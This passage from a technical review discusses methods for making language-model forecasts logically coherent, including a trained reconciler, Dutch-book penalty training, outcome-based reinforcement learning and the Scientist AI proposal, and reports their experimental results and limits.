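Projection and ArbitrageForecaster use only the forecasts and the rules that connect them. When two forecasts about a candidate's winning margin conflict, as in the earlier example, the numbers alone don't show which one to change. But one forecast may rest on recent polls and the other on an article about party rules. Yuan and colleagues' method gives the reasoning behind each forecast to a second model, which revises the forecasts.

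1. **Write related questions.** For each original question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes the complement, a chain of nested events and, where it can, the alternatives that complete a partition. Another model call removes faulty groups. The researchers checked 150 of the approved groups by hand and found no errors. The resulting clusters contain 7.2 questions on average, including the original.
2. **Forecast each question separately.** GPT-5.1 searches the web, with prediction-market sites blocked and results limited to pages published before the question's release. It returns a probability, a short explanation, reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties.
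3. **Reconcile.** A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, receives every question, forecast and explanation in the cluster and answers "yes" or "no" to one of the questions. The revised forecast is the probability it assigns to "yes", divided by the total for "yes" and "no".

The researchers fine-tuned the Qwen model for this task but left GPT-5.1 unchanged. The training loss is

0.33 × accuracy + 0.34 × proximity + 0.33 × consistency.

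- *Accuracy* is the Brier score on the original questions, whose outcomes are known.
- *Proximity* is the mean squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts, over all the questions in the clusters. It discourages the reconciler from reaching coherence by inventing new numbers for the generated questions, most of which have no recorded outcome.
- *Consistency* penalises violations of the logical rules. For complements and partitions, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecasts' total and 1. For nested events, it is the average amount by which a narrower event's forecast exceeds that of the next wider one, multiplied by five.

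All the training questions resolved before March 2026. The test used 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May 10 and July 5, 2026, after both models' training data ended. Of these, 243 came from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices. The two groups counted equally. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Measure | GPT-5.1's forecasts | After reconciliation | Change |
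|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, original questions | 0.1517 | 0.1375 | −9.3% |
| Squared error, complements | 0.0468 | 0.0052 | −88.9% |
| Squared error, partitions | 0.2237 | 0.0220 | −90.2% |
| Average violation, nested events | 0.0186 | 0.0032 | −82.5% |

All four improvements are statistically significant. The Brier score fell by 11.1 percent on market questions and 7.7 percent on dataset questions. It fell by 20 percent on the complements, which had more room to improve.

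The revised forecasts are still incoherent. The probabilities of an event and its complement typically add up to about 0.07 more or less than 1, and the total across a partition is off by about 0.15. A final projection would remove these violations, though it could make some of the original forecasts worse.

### Comparison with simpler repairs

Yuan and colleagues ran five other repairs on the same test questions. In the table, the third column combines complements with larger partitions.

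| Method | Brier score | Complements and partitions | Nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Shrinking forecasts towards their cluster's average | −0.9% | −3% | −24% |
| Making forecasts more extreme | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| GPT-5.1 reconciling directly, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

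The reconciler was significantly more accurate than every alternative except ten-run averaging. It beat averaging by 2.7 percentage points (p = 0.21), and working back from that p-value gives a 95 percent interval from about 1.5 points worse to 7 points better. Reconciliation clearly improves coherence more than averaging does, but the test doesn't establish that it improves accuracy more.

Making forecasts more extreme worked poorly for Yuan and colleagues, but in Alur and colleagues' *AIA Forecaster* it lowered the Brier score of a ten-run average from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Both studies multiplied the log-odds by √3, which turns 0.6 into 0.67. This correction suits forecasters that hedge too much, but Yuan and colleagues applied it to single runs, where it also magnifies noise. It can magnify incoherence too. If an event and its complement are both forecast at 0.6, the correction raises their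 sum from 1.20 to 1.34.

In the last row, GPT-5.1 received the questions, the initial forecasts and a list of the logical rules, and returned probabilities for the whole cluster in one reply. The model could use its own judgment as well as the rules, and without the evidence from the searches, that judgment made the forecasts worse.

### Where the accuracy came from

Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The p-values compare each reduced version's Brier score with that of the full method.

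| Version | Brier score | Complements and partitions | Nested events | p-value for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% | |
| No consistency term in the loss | −9.7% | −52% | −37% | 0.70 |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% | 0.78 |
| No reasoning, only questions and forecasts | −2.7% | −82% | −79% | 0.0002 |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained reconciler | −5.8% | −18% | −2% | 0.17 |

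Removing the consistency term made the forecasts much less coherent but left their accuracy about the same. Without the reasoning, the forecasts were nearly as coherent as with the full method but lost most of the gain in accuracy. The remaining 2.7 percent gain is almost the same as projection achieves from the numbers alone. This suggests that most of the improvement in accuracy comes from reading the reasons behind the forecasts rather than from making them coherent.

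Related questions don't seem to be essential for accuracy either. Accuracy improved by 8.9 percent when the reconciler read ten separate investigations of a single question, without seeing any logically different questions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that all three ingredients are necessary to improve both accuracy and coherence. That is fair for improving both together, but only the reasoning clearly mattered for accuracy alone.

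The other ingredients may still have an effect despite their high p-values. By the same rough calculation, using related questions instead of repeated runs could plausibly improve the Brier score by up to 3.5 percentage points or worsen it by up to 2.7. The consistency term could plausibly change it by about 2 points either way.

The experiment also doesn't show why the reasoning helps the reconciler. Several searches may turn up more facts than a single search would. Alternatively, the reconciler may have learned from past outcomes to spot mistakes in GPT-5.1's reasoning, which would help even with a single explanation. Every version that included reasoning supplied several explanations, so the results don't separate these possibilities. Training a reconciler on one explanation per question would test this directly. If it were as accurate as the full method, the related questions and repeated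 searches would be unnecessary for accuracy.

Showing a model several forecasts with their explanations isn't enough to beat a simple average. Alur and colleagues gave ten forecasts and their reasoning to an untrained model, which tended to overweight outliers and scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean of 0.1140. A version that identified disagreements and searched for facts to settle them scored 0.1125. Its revised forecast replaced the mean only when the model reported high confidence in it, which limited the damage from bad revisions. In the later study, untrained GPT-5.1 also did slightly worse than ten-run averaging (−5.8 against −6.6 percent).

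GPT-5.1's violations on nested events fell by only 2 percent when it revised its answer to one question per reply, even with the whole cluster and its reasoning in view. They disappeared when it answered the whole cluster in one reply, with the rules listed. The listed rules may explain part of this difference, but GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent on share returns without any such list, which suggests that writing the answers together matters more for coherence than seeing the questions together.

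### Cost, scale and known relations

The repairs differ in how much computing they need and in what someone must know before using them.

| Repair | Work for each original question | What must be known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Joint prompt | A share of one prompt | All the questions, but not a list of their relations |
| Averaging | Ten forecasting runs | Nothing |
| Projection | A forecast for every linked question, then a quick calculation | The questions and their relations |
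| ArbitrageForecaster, all ten checks | 49 model calls | How to write related questions for each check |
| Trained reconciler | About seven forecasting runs with web search, then one call to the reconciler | The relations, plus past questions with known outcomes for training |

The reconciler needs fewer searches than ten-run averaging, but its prompts are long because they contain every explanation in the cluster. Yuan and colleagues say that cost and running time prevent them from applying it to many related forecasts. The reconciler also handles only complements, partitions and nested events. It does not cover conjunctions, conditional forecasts or looser connections, such as the one between an election result and next year's tax rate.

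Their test measured coherence only within each cluster. The revised forecasts for an original question and its complement both came from the cluster built around the original. If a user asked about the complement directly, the system would build a new cluster around it, run new searches, and might reach an answer that conflicts with the first. ArbitrageForecaster has the same problem with paraphrases. A service could avoid this problem by storing each cluster and reusing it for linked questions, but it would first have to recognise that the questions are linked.

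For a single important question, averaging several runs is the natural starting point, because it requires no training and no specified relations between events. If the user needs probabilities for a set of linked events, the service can average the runs for each event and then project the averages onto a coherent set of probabilities. The trained reconciler is more complex, and is useful mainly when a service handles many similar questions and has enough resolved ones to train on.

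## Training models to give coherent forecasts

The repairs above don't change the forecasting model, so a service has to reapply them for every new set of questions. Training could change the model so that its answers in separate sessions are consistent without repair.

### Why a perfect text predictor can contradict itself

A model can predict the next word of a text perfectly and still be incoherent, as in the earlier example of two camps of writers. Dragonevskiy proves the general result for two authors who write equal amounts, one who always asserts a claim A and one who always denies it. The author who asserts A writes a share (1 + ρ)/2 of their text formally and the rest informally, while the other does the reverse. Here ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly style correlates with opinion.

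1. By Bayes' rule, a formal passage comes from the author who asserts A with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and an informal passage with probability (1 − ρ)/2.
2. Next-word training uses the logarithmic score, which is proper, so the best predictor states exactly these probabilities. It gives A a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in a formal context and (1 − ρ)/2 in an informal one.
3. A bettor sells a ticket on A at the formal price and buys one at the informal price. The payouts cancel whether or not A is true, which leaves a profit of ρ.

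If ρ is 0.2, the forecasts are 0.6 and 0.4, as in the earlier example, and the bettor makes 0.1 per unit staked. Training favours these forecasts over the coherent alternative of 0.5 in both styles, which would have an average logarithmic penalty of 0.693, compared with 0.673 for the best predictor.

A test would detect the contradiction only by comparing forecasts across styles. Each author is consistent, so the forecasts within a style are a weighted average of two coherent lists, which is itself coherent (for example, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for "not A").

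Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor is right to use style as evidence about the author, but argues that a chatbot user's choice of style is not evidence about A. The forecasts therefore need to match only across formats that the operator has declared equivalent.

This reply works well for arbitrary choices, such as asking for "yes or no" instead of "true or false", but less well when the wording is evidence about the case. For example, a patient who uses the clinical name of a disease may be more likely to have been diagnosed with it. The theorem also doesn't show how closely style and opinion are correlated in real text, or how much of the problem remains after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

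### Guaranteed profit as a penalty

Andrews proposes adding the guaranteed profit to the training loss. A script would generate events with known logical relations, prompt the model for each event's probability, and solve a linear program to find the Dutch book with the largest guaranteed profit. This doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so training could use invented questions or real ones that won't resolve for decades.

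The best bets also show which way to move each forecast. If the best set of bets is unique, a small increase in forecast i changes the guaranteed profit at a rate of −bᵢ, where bᵢ is the stake on that event. In the rain example, the bettor sells the two city forecasts and buys the one for "both", so training would lower the first two and raise the third until each had moved by 1/30 and the profit was zero.

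A moderate penalty can remove a contradiction entirely. In the two-author example with ρ = 0.2, we add λ times the guaranteed profit to the average logarithmic penalty. The best forecasts are then about 0.55 and 0.45 when λ = 0.2, and both are exactly 0.5 when λ is 0.4 or more.

Andrews suggests describing each event in several ways, so that the penalty also covers contradictions between wordings. Andrews also suggests having a second model propose questions based on where earlier penalties were high. Forecasts outside the worst conflict get no correction until that conflict shrinks, but splitting the events into small groups and averaging their penalties would avoid this.

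Andrews reports no training runs for the proposal and intends the penalty only to supplement other training signals, since a coherent model can still be wrong.

### Collapse to uninformative answers

Dragonevskiy tried a penalty of this kind on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights and ran for 1,000 steps, with four random seeds for each version. The control version learned the correct yes-or-no answers to factual questions. The other version saw the same questions but also paid a penalty for two kinds of guaranteed profit:

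- |p(A) + p(not A) − 1|/2, for a statement and its negation in the same format
- |p₁(A) − p₂(A)|/2, for one statement in two formats

The table gives averages over the four seeds, on statements held out of training. Transitivity means that if one mountain is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, the first is higher than the third. Neither version trained on bets about transitivity or conjunctions.

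| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, median profit | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Across formats, mean profit | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Transitivity, mean profit | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Conjunction, mean profit | 0.070 | 0.118 | 0.069 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55% | 86% | 79% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 72% | 95% | 70% |

Teaching the model facts made it more accurate but less coherent on negation, transitivity and conjunction. Adding the penalty almost eliminated the negation errors but reduced accuracy.

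The averages combine seeds with very different results. One run was coherent and reached 86 percent accuracy on facts and 98 percent on chains. In two others, accuracy on chains fell to the level of guessing. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, in which the model either gave every statement a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but had little to do with the truth.

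Both kinds of answer avoid the penalty, because the negation term is zero whenever the forecasts for a statement and its negation add up to 1. The factual questions encouraged accuracy to some extent, but the statements used in the bets had no correct answers to train on. Untrained models can also be coherent without being accurate, but this training rewarded coherent forecasts even when they were inaccurate.

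### Anchoring the forecasts to known answers

A second experiment added a Brier penalty, which Dragonevskiy calls an anchor, for statements in the bets that were known to be true or false. If p is the model's probability for a statement, and t is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, the anchor adds 0.5 × (p − t)². The statement's negation gets the same penalty with 1 − t as the target. Statements about fictional objects had no anchor, since 0.5 is a reasonable answer for them.

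The main version gave the profit penalty a weight of 0.3 and used ten seeds, as did the control. Another version used the original weight of 1 and four seeds. Every 200 steps, the program scored each model's accuracy and coherence on a separate validation set and kept the best checkpoint.

| Measure | Facts only | Anchor and penalty, weight 0.3 | Anchor and penalty, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, median profit | 0.282 | 0.0015 | 0.0003 |
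| Across formats, mean profit | 0.116 | 0.041 | 0.058 |
| Transitivity, mean profit | 0.020 | 0.0015 | 0.0018 |
| Accuracy on facts | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains | 94% | 91% | 95% |

Eight of the ten main runs met the stability criterion that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. Of the other two, one got clearly worse and the other reached 84 percent accuracy on chains instead of the required 85. The remaining profit across formats, 0.041, means that the two forecasts for a statement still differed by about 8 percentage points on average.

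The anchor was probably the main reason the models did not collapse, but the experiment also added checkpoint selection, which could have discarded collapsed versions of a model. Running the original penalty with checkpoint selection and no anchor would separate the two effects. The anchor also needs statements with known answers, so the method that worked requires labels, which the original did not.

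The gain in factual accuracy over the control was too small to distinguish from chance. Similarly, the consistency term in Yuan and colleagues' separately trained reconciler made forecasts more coherent but no more accurate.

### What the penalty added

The anchor pushes a statement towards t and its negation towards 1 − t, so it encourages coherence even without the profit penalty. To measure this effect, Dragonevskiy trained another version with the anchor alone. The median profit on negation fell from 0.282 to 0.118, a factor of about 2.4, and adding the penalty cut it by a further factor of about 80, to 0.0015. Across formats, the anchor alone didn't help. The mean profit was 0.137, compared with 0.116 for the control and 0.041 with the penalty.

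Dragonevskiy also compared training with projecting the untrained model's forecasts onto the coherent set. On 206 groups of real-world statements, projection raised accuracy from 53 to 61 percent for negation pairs but lowered it from 50 to 47 percent for paraphrase pairs.

The drop is consistent with the projection theorem, because accuracy here measures only whether a forecast is on the right side of 50 percent. Suppose a model gives 0.6 and 0.1 to two wordings of a true statement. Projection changes both to 0.35, which reduces the total squared error from 0.97 to 0.845 but also reduces the number of correct answers from one to zero.

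Most of the trained model's large lead over both projection results comes from learning facts, since the control reached 83 percent without any penalty, compared with the trained model's 85 percent. It would be fairer to compare the trained model with the control after projecting the control's answers. This would show whether training on coherence achieves anything that a quick calculation afterwards could not.

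### Larger models and a trader that learns

The same recipe was less reliable on Qwen2.5-7B. Over four seeds, the median profit on negation fell from 0.118 to zero, and the mean profit across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030. But accuracy on facts dropped to 51 percent in one run, and another run narrowly missed the stability criterion. In the control group, checkpoint selection chose the untrained model in two of the four runs, because learning facts harmed coherence more than it improved accuracy.

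Dragonevskiy then either reduced the penalty's weight to 0.15 or raised the anchor's weight to 0.8, with two seeds for each change. None of the four runs collapsed, and accuracy was 76 to 80 percent on facts and at least 98 percent on chains. The 7B failures may come from badly chosen weights, though four runs are too few to establish a reliable setting.

Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from another family, gave similar results. With six seeds per version, the mean profit across formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061, and accuracy on facts was 82 percent, compared with 78 percent for the control. The median profit on negation fell to almost zero in every run, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. At least half of the pairs were therefore almost perfectly coherent, and the rest must have allowed an average profit of about 0.15 or more.

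In all these experiments, a fixed formula supplied the bets. Dragonevskiy also trained a small neural network to choose them, in experiments with the 1.5B model and four seeds. The network divided its stake among four genuine bets and four decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. Its inputs were the prices and surface features, such as shared words, with no labels showing which bets were genuine. The share of its stake on genuine bets rose from about 50 to 75 percent. The forecasting model became about as coherent as it had with the fixed formula, but accuracy on chains was lower, at 74 percent.

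A trader that finds its own bets could be useful on ordinary text, where nobody has listed the logical relations. In this experiment, however, the program that calculated the profits still had access to the real relations. One author ran all the experiments, using models of at most 7 billion parameters, questions built from templates, and probabilities read from the first word of the answer. None of the experiments tested the method on forecasts of future events.

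### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Another approach is to train models on questions whose outcomes are known and hope that their forecasts become coherent. Unlike perfect next-word prediction, perfect performance on this task would produce coherent forecasts, because the correct probabilities given the same information are always coherent.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained Qwen3-8B in this way with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The training set had about 52,000 open-ended questions generated from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On an open-ended question, the model names one answer and gives it a probability q. Its reward is 2 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. As with the Brier score, the model does best by stating its real confidence.

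The training produced the 15 percent fall in arbitrage violations mentioned earlier, although it didn't target coherence. The paper's main text gives 44 percent, but averaging the scores for the individual checks gives 15 percent. The And score fell from 0.016 to 0.004 and the Consequence score from 0.010 to 0.003. The Negation score rose from 0.043 to 0.063, about what a model would get for giving 62 percent to both an event and its complement.

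The reward scores one question at a time, so it never compares the forecast for an event with the forecast for its complement. Most training questions asked for a name or a place, which gave the model little practice with negated questions. Both facts could help explain the worse result on negation, but the experiment tested neither explanation.

Andrews cites several methods that target consistency more directly. Lee and colleagues (2025) propose adding consistency rewards when training forecasters. Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tune models to reduce violations of the martingale property, which requires that forecasts not drift in a predictable direction. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 60 percent today and expects either good or bad news, with equal probability. If the good news would raise the forecast to 80 percent, the bad news must lower it to 40 percent.

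Betz and Richardson (2023) found that self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, made language models trained on synthetic data more coherent. Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the predictions of a separate Bayesian model, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

### Training towards a single distribution

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), at LawZero and elsewhere, have a more ambitious plan. Their paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, sets out requirements for a system called Scientist AI. The system's training objective must be zero when every answer matches the Bayesian posterior (the distribution that results from updating a prior on all the training data) and positive otherwise. A predictor that reached zero would be fully coherent because all its answers would match a single distribution.

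The plan also addresses the two-author problem. Ordinary text would enter the training data as a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time, without any assumption that the claim is true. For example, a record might state that in 2025 the Flat Earth Society made a claim about the Earth's motion. The truth of the claim would be a separate hidden variable that the predictor has to estimate. In the two-author example, such a system could give a probability of 0.6 that a formal writer asserts A, while giving A itself the same probability regardless of the question's style.

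Scientist AI could answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations. Its training objective would penalise explanations whose stated probabilities are inconsistent. But Bengio and colleagues don't provide a finished algorithm for turning text into suitable records, and they expect a real predictor will never represent one consistent distribution exactly. Their requirements describe only the ideal endpoint of training, not how coherent a predictor would be before reaching it.

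Potash's test of seven current models provides a baseline because none of them had this training. Scientist AI would need an average gap below GPT-6.1 Sol's 1.5 percentage points to show that its objective improves coherence. Potash also warns that averaging over explanations does not remove persistent incoherence in the underlying probabilities.

### What the improvement proofs assume

*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) proves that a model can improve without outside feedback by becoming more consistent. Its definition of coherence is narrower than de Finetti's, requiring only that a model give the same distribution over answers to any two equivalent prompts, such as a question and its paraphrase. A model that gave 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its complement under every wording would meet this definition.

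The method replaces the model with the closest one that is coherent in this sense, where distance is averaged over the prompts people are likely to use. The proof is essentially the earlier projection argument, applied to a whole model instead of one list of forecasts. Suppose two equally common wordings of the same question get forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4, and the correct probability is 0.7. Changing both forecasts to 0.5 reduces the mean squared error from 0.05 to 0.04.

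This guarantee holds only if the reference distribution the model is compared with is itself coherent. Correct probabilities are coherent if the two wordings are equivalent, but the distribution of real text may not be. For example, if the reference is the two-author text, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a perfect text predictor already matches it, and projection moves the predictor away from it. The theorem therefore can't settle the disagreement over style, because choosing a reference already assumes an answer.

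Mohri and colleagues also cover references that are only nearly coherent. For squared distance, their condition guarantees an improvement if the typical gap between the reference's two answers is less than half the gap between the model's. This limit can't be relaxed, because if the model gives 0.6 and 0.4 and the reference gives 0.55 and 0.45, projecting both of the model's answers to 0.5 leaves their squared distance from the reference unchanged. For the logarithmic score, this version of the guarantee also requires every probability to stay above some minimum.

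In practice, a developer would use a sample of prompts, and the paper's most general bound would then guarantee an improvement only if incoherence accounts for more than half of the model's total distance from the reference, plus an extra margin for sampling error. Many models would probably not meet this condition, because most of a model's error can be common to all its answers. Stronger assumptions about the distance give a more direct guarantee. The theorems also assume that averaging any two permitted models gives another permitted model, which is not generally true of neural networks of a fixed size.

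### Whether training carries over to other checks

Training a model on one coherence rule doesn't necessarily make its forecasts follow another. Dragonevskiy used the series of checks on increasingly large groups to predict that training on pairs would improve coherence on new pairs but not on larger groups.

The results for conjunctions fit this prediction. After the first experiment, the mean profit on them was 0.069, almost the same as the untrained model's 0.070. But transitivity improved in all ten main runs of the second experiment, even though it involves three statements. The untrained model's mean profit on transitivity was only 0.0036, so there was little room to improve. The larger effect was to prevent the rise to 0.020 that training on facts alone caused. Dragonevskiy suggests that the benefit extends to questions that share vocabulary with the training pairs, since the transitivity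 questions used the same relations, such as "higher than".

The training also worked on a new wording of negation. The bets had used the Russian for "it is not the case that", and Dragonevskiy tested Phi-3.5-mini with "it is false that". The median profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the control. It had been almost zero with the original wording, so a small part of what the model learned was specific to that phrase.

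Outcome training had broader but less even effects. It improved results on most of the ten checks on long-range questions but worsened them on negation. No experiment has yet combined the full linear-program penalty with outcome training on real forecasting questions. A useful trial would train on some logical rules and test on others, such as those for partitions and conditional forecasts. It would also score the model on resolved questions, to check whether it had become coherent by giving uninformative answers.
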